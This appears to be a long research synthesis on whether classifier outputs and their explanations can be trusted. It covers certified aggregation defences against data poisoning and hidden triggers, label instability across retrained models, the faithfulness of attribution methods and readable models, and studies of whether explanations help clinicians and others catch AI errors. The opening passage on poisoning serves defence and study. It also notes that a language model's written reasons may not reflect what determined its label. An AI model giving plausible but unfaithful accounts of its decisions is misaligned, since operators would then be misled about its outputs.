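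Accuracy is lower because each sub-model learns from a small part of the data. The last column below shows the number of additions or removals at which half the test images were still both correctly labelled and certified.

| Images | Sub-models | Accuracy | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 96% | 448 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 56% | 4 |
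| Small photographs of ten kinds of object | 50 | 70% | 9 |
| Small photographs of ten kinds of object | 250 | 56% | 5 |

More sub-models allow a larger lead in principle, but on the harder images the sub-models became so inaccurate that the guarantee shrank. If only the labels are in doubt, accuracy falls much less, because every sub-model can learn general features from all the images without using their labels. On the small photographs, this version was 89% accurate with 1,000 sub-models and withstood 392 changed labels.

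*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers hidden triggers, provided the attacker could not have succeeded by changing the input alone. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method by using each example in more than one sub-model. The original method can never withstand more changes than half the number of sub-models, so guaranteeing an output against 250 added documents would take at least 500 separately trained language models, all in agreement. Like a certificate for inputs, this guarantee does not show that the label is right. If the radiologists missed the same tumours throughout the collection, every part of the data contains their mistake.

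### Should operators see the instability?

Researchers disagree about whether to tell operators that a label is unstable or to have developers deal with it first. Frohnapfel and colleagues want operators to see each case's conflict ratio, which is the share of competing models that give the minority label. The ratio is 0.41 for the split of 60 to 41, and its maximum is 0.5. They argue that often only the organisation using a system knows whom it will be applied to, so that organisation needs a way to judge whether the output is reliable enough for each person. Marx and colleagues add that people whose outcome depends on the choice of model should be able to contest it.

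However, the ratio depends on which models count as competitors. Frohnapfel and colleagues' experiments included models up to 10 percentage points less accurate than the best. An operator might reasonably ask why a clearly worse model's output should cast doubt on a better model's.

Alternatively, developers can combine many retrained models and withhold the label when they disagree too much. Cooper and colleagues did this with census records, requiring a self-consistency of at least 0.75. A typical single model was wrong on 17% of cases. The combined model was wrong on 8% of the cases it answered and would have been wrong on nearly 40% of the rest. Lockfisch and colleagues also found that combined models were more accurate when they answered only if all members agreed, but on chest X-rays some errors remained because every member made them. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing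 Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) argues that combining models also makes the result harder to explain, because the members may use the patient's data differently. It proposes training a single model to be more stable instead.

Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the 78 models assigns, on the principle that doubt should favour the accused. Compared with the scoring models they started from, this cut the false alarm rate from 43% to 28% but raised the miss rate from 17% to 31%. Among the 1,881 releases in the test, that meant about 203 fewer false alarms and 77 more misses. The policy therefore does less harm only if a miss is less than about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm. It would be a poor rule for cancer screening, where a miss is usually much worse than a false alarm.

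The people affected may not accept a purely technical solution. In *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024), 357 online participants disliked both arbitrarily using a single model and choosing between models at random. They preferred to have a person decide.

An unstable label matters more when the scores behind it are further from the operator's threshold. Suppose again that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is 10%. If a patient's true risk is 11%, the expected harm is 0.89 units with treatment and 0.99 without, so it makes little difference if the label flips between retrained models. If the true risk is 40%, the figures are 0.6 and 3.6, and not treating the patient because a model puts the risk at 9% would be a serious mistake. Both patients could have a conflict ratio of 0.41, so the ratio alone doesn't show how much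 harm an unstable label could cause.

Developers should therefore average several models first, since this usually improves accuracy and requires no extra work from the operator. If the retrained models still give widely different risks on both sides of the operator's threshold, the range is worth showing because it is a reason to order another test. None of these studies measured whether operators decide better when they see such a range. They may not, because in the house-price experiments described earlier, people who saw separate ratings for natural variation and gaps in the AI's knowledge responded to both in the same way.

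## What makes an explanation true of the classifier

When a classifier labels a vehicle "tank", a calibrated score shows how often labels with that score are right, but not whether the classifier relied on the turret or on the muddy field around it. Many products add an explanation to show what the classifier relied on. An operator can use the explanation to judge the label only if it correctly describes how the classifier reached the label.

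### Four questions an explanation can answer

Different kinds of explanation answer different questions, as the case of a refused loan shows.

| Question | Kind of explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which features mattered? | Feature attribution | Debt added 35 points to the estimated risk |
| What change would alter the output? | Counterfactual | With $1,000 less debt, the bank would have approved the loan |
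| Which past cases are similar? | Examples | Three earlier applicants with similar records defaulted |
| What rule does the model follow? | The model itself, or a simpler copy | Risk is high when large debts and missed payments occur together |

For images, a feature attribution is usually a heatmap that colours the pixels that supposedly mattered. Similar cases shown as an explanation need more caution than they seem to, because the software may choose them by a measure of similarity that the classifier doesn't use. They also may not be the training cases that most influenced the model.

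### One loan, explained in different ways

Suppose a bank's model estimates the risk of default from two facts, and the bank refuses any loan with a risk above 25%.

| | No missed payment | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Debt of $20,000 or less | 10% | 20% |
| Debt above $20,000 | 30% | 70% |

An applicant who owes $21,000 and has missed a payment has an estimated risk of 70%. A typical applicant, with neither problem, has a risk of 10%.

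SHAP, a common attribution method, gives each of the two features a share of the 60-point difference. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the points each one adds. If debt comes first, it adds 20 points and the missed payment then adds 40. If the missed payment comes first, it adds 10 and debt then adds 50. Debt therefore gets (20 + 50)/2, or 35 points, and the missed payment gets (40 + 10)/2, or 25.

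LIME, another common method, runs the model on altered copies of the case and fits a weighted sum to the outputs, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. If all four combinations in the table count equally, LIME also gives 35 and 25. If the typical applicant counts for almost nothing because both features differ from the original case, the figures approach 50 and 40. Two standard methods can therefore give different figures for the same output even when both are calculated correctly.

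A counterfactual is the smallest change that would reverse the decision. Reducing the debt by $1,000 lowers the risk to 20%, so the bank would approve the loan. Removing the missed payment lowers it only to 30%, so the bank would still refuse. Someone who subtracted the SHAP values from 70% would expect risks of 35% and 45%, and would wrongly conclude that neither change was enough for approval.

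Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by running it on the changed application, but this shows only what the model would do. If the applicant borrowed $1,000 from a relative to reduce the recorded debt, the model would approve the loan although the true risk had hardly changed. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, adds that the "smallest" change may differ from one person to another, since $1,000 is much easier for some people to find.

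### Faithful or merely plausible

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what actually determined the output, and plausible to the extent that it looks reasonable to a person. Rudin describes a neural network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of machine. A faithful heatmap would have highlighted the word, and because that looks wrong, it would have helped people notice the fault. A heatmap that highlighted the lungs would have hidden the fault because it looked plausible.

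A simpler copy of a model can also misrepresent how the model works, even when their outputs match closely. In another of Rudin's examples, a model predicts arrests from age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. A copy that used race might make nearly the same predictions, but an explanation that the original model labelled someone high-risk because of race would be false.

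In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. A heatmap that stays the same after this can't be describing what the network learned. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same heatmaps throughout. Plain gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the output, changed as they should, and so did GradCAM. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible, but the positive and negative values showing which pixels counted for or against the label no longer matched the original.

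Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised the training images and did no better than chance on new ones, but some of their heatmaps still clearly traced the handwritten digits. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces similar pictures. Appearance is therefore a poor way to judge a heatmap.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the results depend on the task. When an image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and passed the test. This weakens the case against the method, but passing shows only that a heatmap depends on the weights. A heatmap that marks the right place still doesn't show how the classifier used what was there. In an example from Rudin, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same dog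 photograph look essentially the same.

### What an attribution cannot show

Suppose a model estimates risk from income alone. It gives an applicant who earns $40,000 a risk of 30%, which is also the average for all applicants. SHAP gives income a value of zero because the applicant's estimate doesn't differ from the average. The model might put the risk at 10% for someone earning $45,000, or at 30% for everyone. The attribution is zero in both cases, so it can't show whether a higher income would lower the applicant's estimated risk.

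*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) generalises this problem. Its main theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the model's output minus the average output for a set of comparison cases. It is linear if, whenever the model adds up separate effects, each feature gets the value it would have had on its own.

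The theorem also assumes that some comparison cases lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about, and that the type of model is flexible enough to behave one way inside that range and another way outside it. Neural networks are usually flexible enough, but models that only compute a weighted sum are not.

Suppose a user applies some rule to the attribution to decide whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. By the theorem, the rule's guaranteed success rates for the two kinds of model add up to at most 100%, which tossing a coin also achieves.

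This worst-case result shows that some models defeat any such rule, but not that the models people use do. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, for one family of simple curves, the sign of the attribution is misleading at least a quarter of the time on average. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and varied single features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing at whether a feature should go up or down, or whether the output was sensitive to it. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables. On images, every method was close to guessing, but each feature was a single pixel, which few operators would ask about.

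People do draw the inferences that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took near-zero Shapley values, the quantity SHAP computes, to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem doesn't undermine SHAP as a way to divide a prediction's difference from the average among the features. To learn how changing a feature would affect the prediction, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing it and running the model again, many times if necessary.

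*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when features are correlated, separate scores for each feature can't describe even some very simple functions. It proposes scoring groups of features together. In the loan example, this would mean reporting that debt and the missed payment jointly added 60 points.

### Calibration on altered inputs

LIME and SHAP run the classifier on inputs with parts removed or replaced, such as a photograph with some areas blacked out, and build their explanations from the resulting probabilities. Few training examples resemble these inputs, so those probabilities may be badly wrong.

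Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, found that calibrating a model on ordinary inputs doesn't reliably calibrate it on altered ones. For one image classifier, standard temperature scaling increased the largest calibration error on altered images, measured differently from ECE, from 0.26 to 0.31. Their method, ReCalX, fits a separate temperature for each degree of alteration, and reduced that error to 0.008 without changing any predicted labels.

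Better calibration also made explanations more stable. Across four classifiers, slight changes to an image shifted LIME's explanations 12% to 23% less than before, and SHAP's 5% to 23% less, with removed areas set to zero. Miscalibration is therefore one cause of instability, but most of the instability remained.

On tabular data, the researchers removed the features ranked most important and retrained the model. In one dataset, removing the top three raised the loss by 33% when they ranked features with ReCalX and by 24% when they ranked them without it. This suggests that ReCalX finds more useful features, but retraining creates a new model, so the test is only indirect evidence of which features the original model used.

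Decker and colleagues also prove a limit on how far miscalibration can distort a single explanation, but the limit is too loose to reassure an operator. At 95% confidence, it allows an average squared error of 4.9 even with perfect calibration, although two SHAP explanations of a probability can never differ by more than 4 on that measure. The practical case for recalibration therefore rests on the experiments.

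### A high score does not mean a faithful explanation

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Li, 2026) tested whether operators can trust explanations when the classifier is confident. It studied two classifiers that choose among options supplied with each request, such as which department should handle a message. Laya has public weights, while Jev is available only through its developer's online service.

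To measure faithfulness, Brom and Li deleted words from short requests, starting with those ranked most important. If the ranking is faithful, the probability of the chosen option should fall quickly. They first ranked words by occlusion, which deletes each word separately and measures the effect. Across four versions and languages of Laya, an average of 49% to 63% of the original probability remained during the deletions, compared with 68% to 79% when they deleted words in random order. The explanations were informative on average, but their quality was only weakly to moderately related to the score, and the direction of that relation varied between tests.

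Occlusion, which measures how a classifier's probability changes when a word is deleted, can explain one decision well and another hardly at all, even when both probabilities are close to 1. When a Portuguese request asked for the time difference between California and New York, the classifier Laya chose the right kind of task with a probability of 0.997. Deleting the Portuguese word for "time" removed almost all of that probability. Another Portuguese request, for notifications about calendar events, got a probability of 0.9999, but deleting any single word made no difference because the remaining words were enough to identify the task.

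For a request of up to eight words, software can compute exact Shapley values by running the model on every combination of words, which takes at most 256 runs. Longer documents have far too many combinations for this method. Deleting words in Shapley order lowered the score faster than deleting them in occlusion order in all six comparisons. Laya's more confident decisions had slightly more faithful Shapley rankings, but the correlation was only 0.20 to 0.25, too weak for an operator to use confidence to decide which explanations to trust. Software can instead measure the faithfulness of each explanation.

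How well a decision can be explained also depends on access to the model. Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, which often hides a word's effect. Brom and Li could show that at least one word mattered in 60% to 70% of Jev's decisions, but could identify the most important word or phrase in only 17% to 21%.

A list of important words can also miss influences outside the text. After further training, one version of Laya chose the right option out of five 42% of the time without seeing the request, apparently because it had learned which options were common.

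### The case for readable models

If explanations of opaque models are unreliable, an organisation could instead use a model that people can read directly. Rudin argues for this in high-stakes decisions, and the argument can be set out in six premises.

1. People who make high-stakes decisions need explanations they can rely on.
2. An explanation of an opaque model is a simpler copy of it, so it must sometimes be wrong about the model.
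3. Operators can't tell when it is wrong.
4. A readable model is its own explanation and is therefore always faithful.
5. For most high-stakes tasks, some readable model is about as accurate as the best opaque one.
6. Building the readable model costs less than the errors it prevents.

The first premise is reasonable whenever an operator uses an explanation to accept or reject an output. The second is true of simpler copies of the model because, as Rudin points out, a copy that matched the model everywhere would make the original unnecessary. But a counterfactual or an exact Shapley value is a true statement about part of the model's behaviour, not a copy of the model, and its weakness is that it leaves a lot out.

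The heatmap tests show that operators usually can't tell a faithful explanation from a plausible one by looking. But developers can sometimes measure faithfulness for them, as Brom and Li did for short texts, so the third premise fits most current displays better than it fits the displays that could be built.

Whether a readable model needs a separate explanation depends on its size. Rudin suggests that people can keep about seven items in mind at once, and warns that some methods build decision trees with 200 conditions when five would be enough. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of policy decisions in which supposedly readable models were not inherently easier to explain.

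Readable models help operators see which factors a model leaves out. Rudin notes that COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, does not use the seriousness of the current charge, and that many judges may not know this. A published list of inputs would also show this omission, but only a readable formula shows how much weight each input has. Models with fewer inputs also leave less room for data-entry errors. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and if staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

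### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin's best-known evidence that interpretable models can be as accurate as opaque ones is a list of three rules. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On records from a Florida county, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. This is a strong argument against paying for COMPAS, but it doesn't rule out a more accurate opaque model.

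Rudin also gives a general reason to expect that some accurate models are readable. If many different models are almost equally accurate, as research on predictive multiplicity suggests, at least one of them is probably simple. This doesn't prove that a simple, accurate model exists, but it is a good reason to look for one.

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a strong candidate for a readable model of tabular data. It learns a curve for each feature, sometimes adds effects for pairs of features, and sums the results, so a doctor can see how a patient's age changes the score. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), the EBM had an average AUC of 0.908 on 24 real tables, against 0.909 for LightGBM, a leading method that combines many decision trees. On this evidence, choosing the readable model loses almost no accuracy.

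That comparison left out the newest competitors, which are large networks pretrained on many tables. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the ratings from TabArena, a public benchmark, as of the end of October 2026. The ratings work like chess ratings, and a lead of 400 points means an expected win on about 91% of comparisons (*Xiaomi-TabLDM*, 2026). The last column shows how much lower the best method's error was, on average.

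| Method, on 38 classification tables | Rating | Error reduction available from the best method |
|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 (pretrained network) | 1,929 | 4% |
| XGBoost (many decision trees) | 1,365 | 20% |
| EBM (readable curves) | 1,302 | 22% |
| Linear model | 1,070 | 32% |

By these ratings, XGBoost would beat the EBM on about 59% of tables, but LimiX-2 would beat the EBM on about 97%. The last column makes the size of the loss easier to judge. For two-class tasks, the benchmark's error is 1 minus the AUC, so a 22% lower error than an EBM with an AUC of 0.90 would mean an AUC of about 0.92. The gap also seems to be growing. In *TabArena* (2025), the leading method was 277 points ahead of the EBM across all tasks, and by October 2026 it was 703 points ahead, although ratings from different sets of competitors are only roughly comparable.

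The simplest models can lose far more accuracy. *XNNTab* (2025) compares methods by F1, a measure of accuracy that here counts every class equally. Logistic regression scored 0.78 against XGBoost's 0.82 on one table, but 0.36 against 0.97 on another. Developers can't easily predict which readable method will work. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested seven such methods on 79 classification tables and found no stable ranking. They also found that methods designed to produce very compact models took much longer to train. That supports Rudin's concession that readable models take effort, but the extra computing time is worthwhile if a serious decision depends on the result.

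Images are harder because a rule about individual pixels would mean nothing to a person. Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a new image with typical parts of training images. It might label a bird a clay-colored sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the opaque networks they are based on. The comparisons determine the label, so the explanation is faithful at that level. But a deep network still computes the similarity, and an analyst can't see why it matched one turret to another.

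*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes another image classifier designed to show how much each patch of an image contributes to its output. Its heatmaps changed greatly when the researchers randomised its weights, so they pass the test that Guided Backpropagation failed. However, they only show where in the image the evidence was, and don't explain how the classifier used it.

Working with text, Brom and Li replaced the last part of Laya with one that added up separate contributions. Accuracy fell by 29 percentage points in Portuguese and 32 in English, and the contributions still did not correspond to individual words. This is only one design, but it shows that making a classifier more readable can greatly reduce its accuracy.

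Readable models are therefore often nearly as accurate as opaque ones on tables, though this is less true now than in 2018 and doubtful for images and text. A hospital that predicts sepsis from a table of measurements should try an EBM first and use a more opaque model only if it is clearly more accurate on local patients. Rudin's more modest proposal is that anyone introducing an opaque model should have to report how accurate readable alternatives are. This makes sense even where the opaque model is more accurate, because the buyer can then judge whether the extra accuracy is worth the loss of readability.

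### Reasons written by a language model

A language model that sorts security alerts can write that it chose "attack" because someone logged in from an unfamiliar country at 3 a.m. This explanation resembles a feature attribution in words and is usually very plausible, but the model generates it the same way as any other text. Training the model to give right answers or convincing reasons does not necessarily make the explanation match what determined the label.

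A written reason can have caused the label only if the model wrote the reason first and then computed the label from text that included it. Even then, other parts of the alert may have mattered more, and some of the models that Müller and colleagues tested reached an answer early in their written reasoning.

An organisation can test written reasons like other explanations, by changing the input. If the label remains "attack" after the tester replaces the unfamiliar country with the usual one, the country was not necessary to the decision. The late hour might have been enough alone, so the tester should also change both together. If the label reverses when the tester changes a detail missing from the reason, such as the username, the reason left out something important. The tester should repeat each run, since a language model may give different labels for the same input.

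A written reason that fails these tests is not a faithful explanation, but it may still be a good argument. The analyst can check the log, confirm the unfamiliar country and decide that the alert deserves investigation. The confirmed country is evidence about this alert, but it doesn't show how the model reached its label or whether the model will be right about the next alert.

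## Whether explanations help people catch errors

The main argument for giving operators explanations is that seeing why a classifier produced an output lets them reject it when it is wrong. To test this, researchers have to include wrong outputs, show explanations to only some participants, and count how many wrong outputs each group rejects. Many experiments test something weaker, such as whether explanations increase trust or average accuracy.

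Trust is a poor measure of whether explanations help, because it can change while decisions stay the same. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 22 general practitioners each diagnosed 40 simulated patients with lung disease, using advice from a conversational AI. The AI explained its advice with a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. Average trust ranged from 3.0 out of 5 for tables to 4.2 for highlighted text, but accuracy ranged only from 95.5% to 97.3%, with no significant differences between formats. Accuracy this high left little room for any format to help, and the study had no group without explanations.

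Average accuracy can also mislead, because it can rise while operators catch fewer errors. Suppose a classifier with two labels is right on 80 of 100 cases, and an operator accepts 70% of its right outputs and 70% of its wrong ones. The operator accepts 56 right outputs and rejects 6 wrong ones, making 62 correct decisions. If explanations raise acceptance to 80% of each, the total rises to 64 + 4 = 68, but the operator now catches only 4 of the 20 errors instead of 6. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is an extreme case, because its participants saw only correct advice, so accepting more of it could only improve their accuracy.

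Strong and colleagues describe a clinician study in which explanations improved overall performance, which counted both agreeing with correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. A combined measure like this can rise while people catch fewer errors, as in the example, so the improvement doesn't show that clinicians caught more errors. Strong and colleagues also list the study among three that linked reliance to overreliance or similar biases.

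### A biased model with a visible fault

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested the argument directly in an experiment published in 2023 and described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each saw nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

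Clinicians assessed two cases without AI, with a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. Another six cases came with an AI's ratings, three from a standard model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to rate pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the X-rays. The last case came with advice from an imaginary colleague. The table shows the change in accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points.

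| Model | Rating only | Rating and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased models, but this difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, which is consistent with a useful benefit but not with a full recovery.

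The heatmaps showed obvious faults. The one for the model biased by age highlighted features such as bone density instead of the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, that the team had expected clinicians to notice such explanations and stop relying on the model. The biased models mainly led clinicians to diagnose diseases that patients did not have, and the heatmaps did little to prevent this.

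### Poor heatmaps or untrained readers?

One interpretation is that heatmaps are poor explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% accurate with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% accurate with both the prediction and a heatmap. The last increase was not significant. Surgeons in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* rated heatmaps the least effective type of explanation overall. One complained that a heatmap showed where the AI was looking but not whether it was confident.

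Another interpretation is that nobody had taught the clinicians to read heatmaps properly. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating, and Suman Pal, a hospital physician who was not involved in the study, called for research on how to train them. The experiment can't show which interpretation is right, because it did not compare trained clinicians with untrained ones.

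Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, gave 31 medical geneticists a short tutorial and asked them to decide from 18 photographs of faces which of five genetic syndromes, if any, each person had. The geneticists answered alone, then again with an AI's probabilities. Thirteen of them also saw heatmaps and scores for how much the eyes, nose and mouth had influenced its output. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI misdiagnosed one of the three faces for each syndrome.

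When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by about 21 percentage points in both groups. When it was right, accuracy rose by 19 points without the explanations and 15 with them, but the difference was not significant. When the AI was wrong, confidence in the diagnosis fell slightly more with explanations (by 0.15 on a five-point scale) than without them (0.06). This larger drop could be useful in a clinic, where a doubtful geneticist can seek more information, but the groups were so small that the estimates were very uncertain.

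One face belonged to a patient with Kabuki syndrome, but the AI gave a different syndrome a probability of 89.5%. The heatmap highlighted the eyebrows, which can be a sign of Kabuki syndrome. Geneticists who saw the heatmap were less confident, yet their accuracy fell further than that of geneticists who saw only the probabilities. An expert on the research team suggested that many clinicians may not know this sign. The tutorial explained how heatmaps work, but using this one also required knowledge of the disease. Two participants said they still didn't know how to use the explanations, so the study is only weak evidence against the value of better training.

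Even a clinician who reads a heatmap correctly may not gain much. A heatmap centred on the bones is a good reason to ignore the model's rating, but the patient may still have pneumonia. The clinician then has to make the diagnosis without the model's help, and clinicians without AI were right 73% of the time.

### Explanations that persuade

Explanations in words have a similar problem. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noted that earlier experiments had mostly used AI systems much more accurate than the participants, so they chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from a law-school admission test. About 100 people completed each version of each task. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and confidence score.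 Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the law-school questions.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence score were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlighted words were right 88% of the time. Adding explanations to the score did not significantly improve accuracy in any task. For the beer reviews and law-school questions, this was because explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

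An explanation of this kind presents the case for one answer. If a review opens with praise and ends in disappointment, an AI that wrongly calls it positive will highlight the praise, and a hurried reader may read no further. Bansal and colleagues tried showing the evidence for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final accuracy did not improve. Highlights chosen by one of the researchers worked no better than those chosen by the software, which suggests that poor highlighting was not the main problem.

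Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw an explanation of its answer were 5 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the score. The researchers suggest this was because most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were easy to spot.

In a more recent experiment, reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. There were four groups of 60, and all of them saw an AI model's overall verdict. One group saw only that verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical specifications, a third also saw written explanations, and the fourth saw the overall verdict with both additions.

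| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| All verdicts, explained | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Accuracy was highest in the group that caught the fewest errors. The AI's advice was correct for 75% of the cars, so people became more accurate by accepting more of it, and accepting all of it would have been more accurate than any group was. Written explanations significantly improved accuracy but did not make people better at telling right advice from wrong. Their small effect on how often people rejected wrong advice could easily have been due to chance.

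The separate verdicts affected decisions only when they agreed. In those cases, seeing them raised acceptance of correct advice from 71% to 80% and cut rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25%. Participants apparently treated the agreement as confirmation, although both verdicts came from the same model and could share its mistakes. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether the verdicts agreed or conflicted. Ignoring conflicts therefore did not make participants' decisions less accurate, and the experiment does not show whether people would respond to conflicts that did signal errors. The participants were ordinary car buyers who never learned whether they were right.

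### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain. These results therefore needn't mean that people can't resist a plausible explanation. An explanation won't help if checking it takes about as much work as doing the task.

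Simple arithmetic illustrates the idea. Let q be the chance that the output is wrong, L the loss from accepting a wrong output, c the cost of checking the explanation and T the cost of doing the task unaided. Suppose that checking always reveals an error, after which the operator does the task and gets it right. The expected costs are:

- accepting without checking: q × L
- checking: c + q × T
- doing the task alone: T.

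In the table, q is 20% and accepting a wrong output is as bad as losing 30 minutes of work. All losses are in minutes.

| Task and check | Accept | Check | Do the task alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-minute task, 1-minute check | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| 10-minute task, 5-minute check | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| 1-minute task, 1-minute check | 6 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 10-minute task, 1-minute check that reveals a fifth of errors | 6 | 6.2 | 10 |

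Checking is the best choice only in the first row. A slow check makes blind acceptance more attractive, and an easy task makes the explanation unnecessary. The last row shows that a quick check isn't enough if it misses most errors. With these figures, a one-minute check has to reveal more than a quarter of the errors to be worthwhile.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 online participants, who had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. For some participants, the software also drew the AI's route, which passed through a wall whenever the answer was wrong. Drawing the route reduced acceptance of wrong answers on the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, but there was no detectable reduction on small and medium ones.

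Written directions such as "left, up, right" described the same route but were much harder to follow. People who saw them accepted more wrong answers on medium and large mazes than people who saw the drawn route, and did no better than people with no explanation. In another experiment, raising the reward for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

In the most striking version, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. The group was very small. The result is also less useful than it looks, because software that can detect a route crossing a wall could reject the answer without an operator. Operators are most needed for errors that the system can't detect.

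Higher stakes increase both the value of a conclusive check and the danger of a weak one. If a wrong output loses 300 minutes instead of 30, the expected loss in the table's last row is 60 minutes for accepting the output, about 49 for checking it and 10 for doing the task alone. An operator who can do the task reliably should therefore do it rather than depend on the explanation. Many operators can't do it reliably, which is often why the organisation bought a classifier.

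### Which serious decisions can be checked

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They classified 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In 24, the explanations did not allow verification. People working with the AI beat both people alone and the AI alone in only three of these tasks, and in those three the AI's answer and score were enough without the explanations. In the other five, which included mazes and trivia questions, the explanations allowed verification and the combination beat both. Fok and Weld classified the tasks after the results were known, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

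Whether an explanation lets people verify the AI's answer matters more than its format. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the reader can confirm the answer at once. If it calls a review positive and highlights some praise, the reader still can't tell whether the review is positive overall. Fok and Weld therefore consider verifiability more important than faithfulness for a single decision.

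Some security alerts meet this condition. A classifier that labels suspicious traffic harmless because it comes from the company's own scanner can link to the scanner's schedule and its entry in the asset database. Reading these takes much less time than a full investigation. Software that flags a benefit claim as over the income limit can show a caseworker the relevant line of a payslip.

With images, an explanation often helps people check only positive results. A classifier that reports a fracture can mark where a radiologist should look. If it reports no fracture, it has nothing to mark, and the radiologist has to search the whole image for one it missed. Fok and Weld describe the same asymmetry in mazes, where a valid route proves that an exit can be reached, but an invalid route doesn't prove that it can't.

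Predictions are the hardest to check because an operator cannot look up whether a patient will develop sepsis tonight or a prisoner will reoffend within two years. An explanation may still expose a faulty input. If it shows that a low sepsis risk depends on a missing blood count that the software filled in, a nurse can discount the score. Checking inputs this way will not catch a wrong prediction made from correct data.

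Checking an explanation also requires knowledge of the subject. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues on diagnosing skin conditions. Explanations increased overreliance among lay people, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. A lay person may be unable to check the stated reason against the patient's skin as a physician can.

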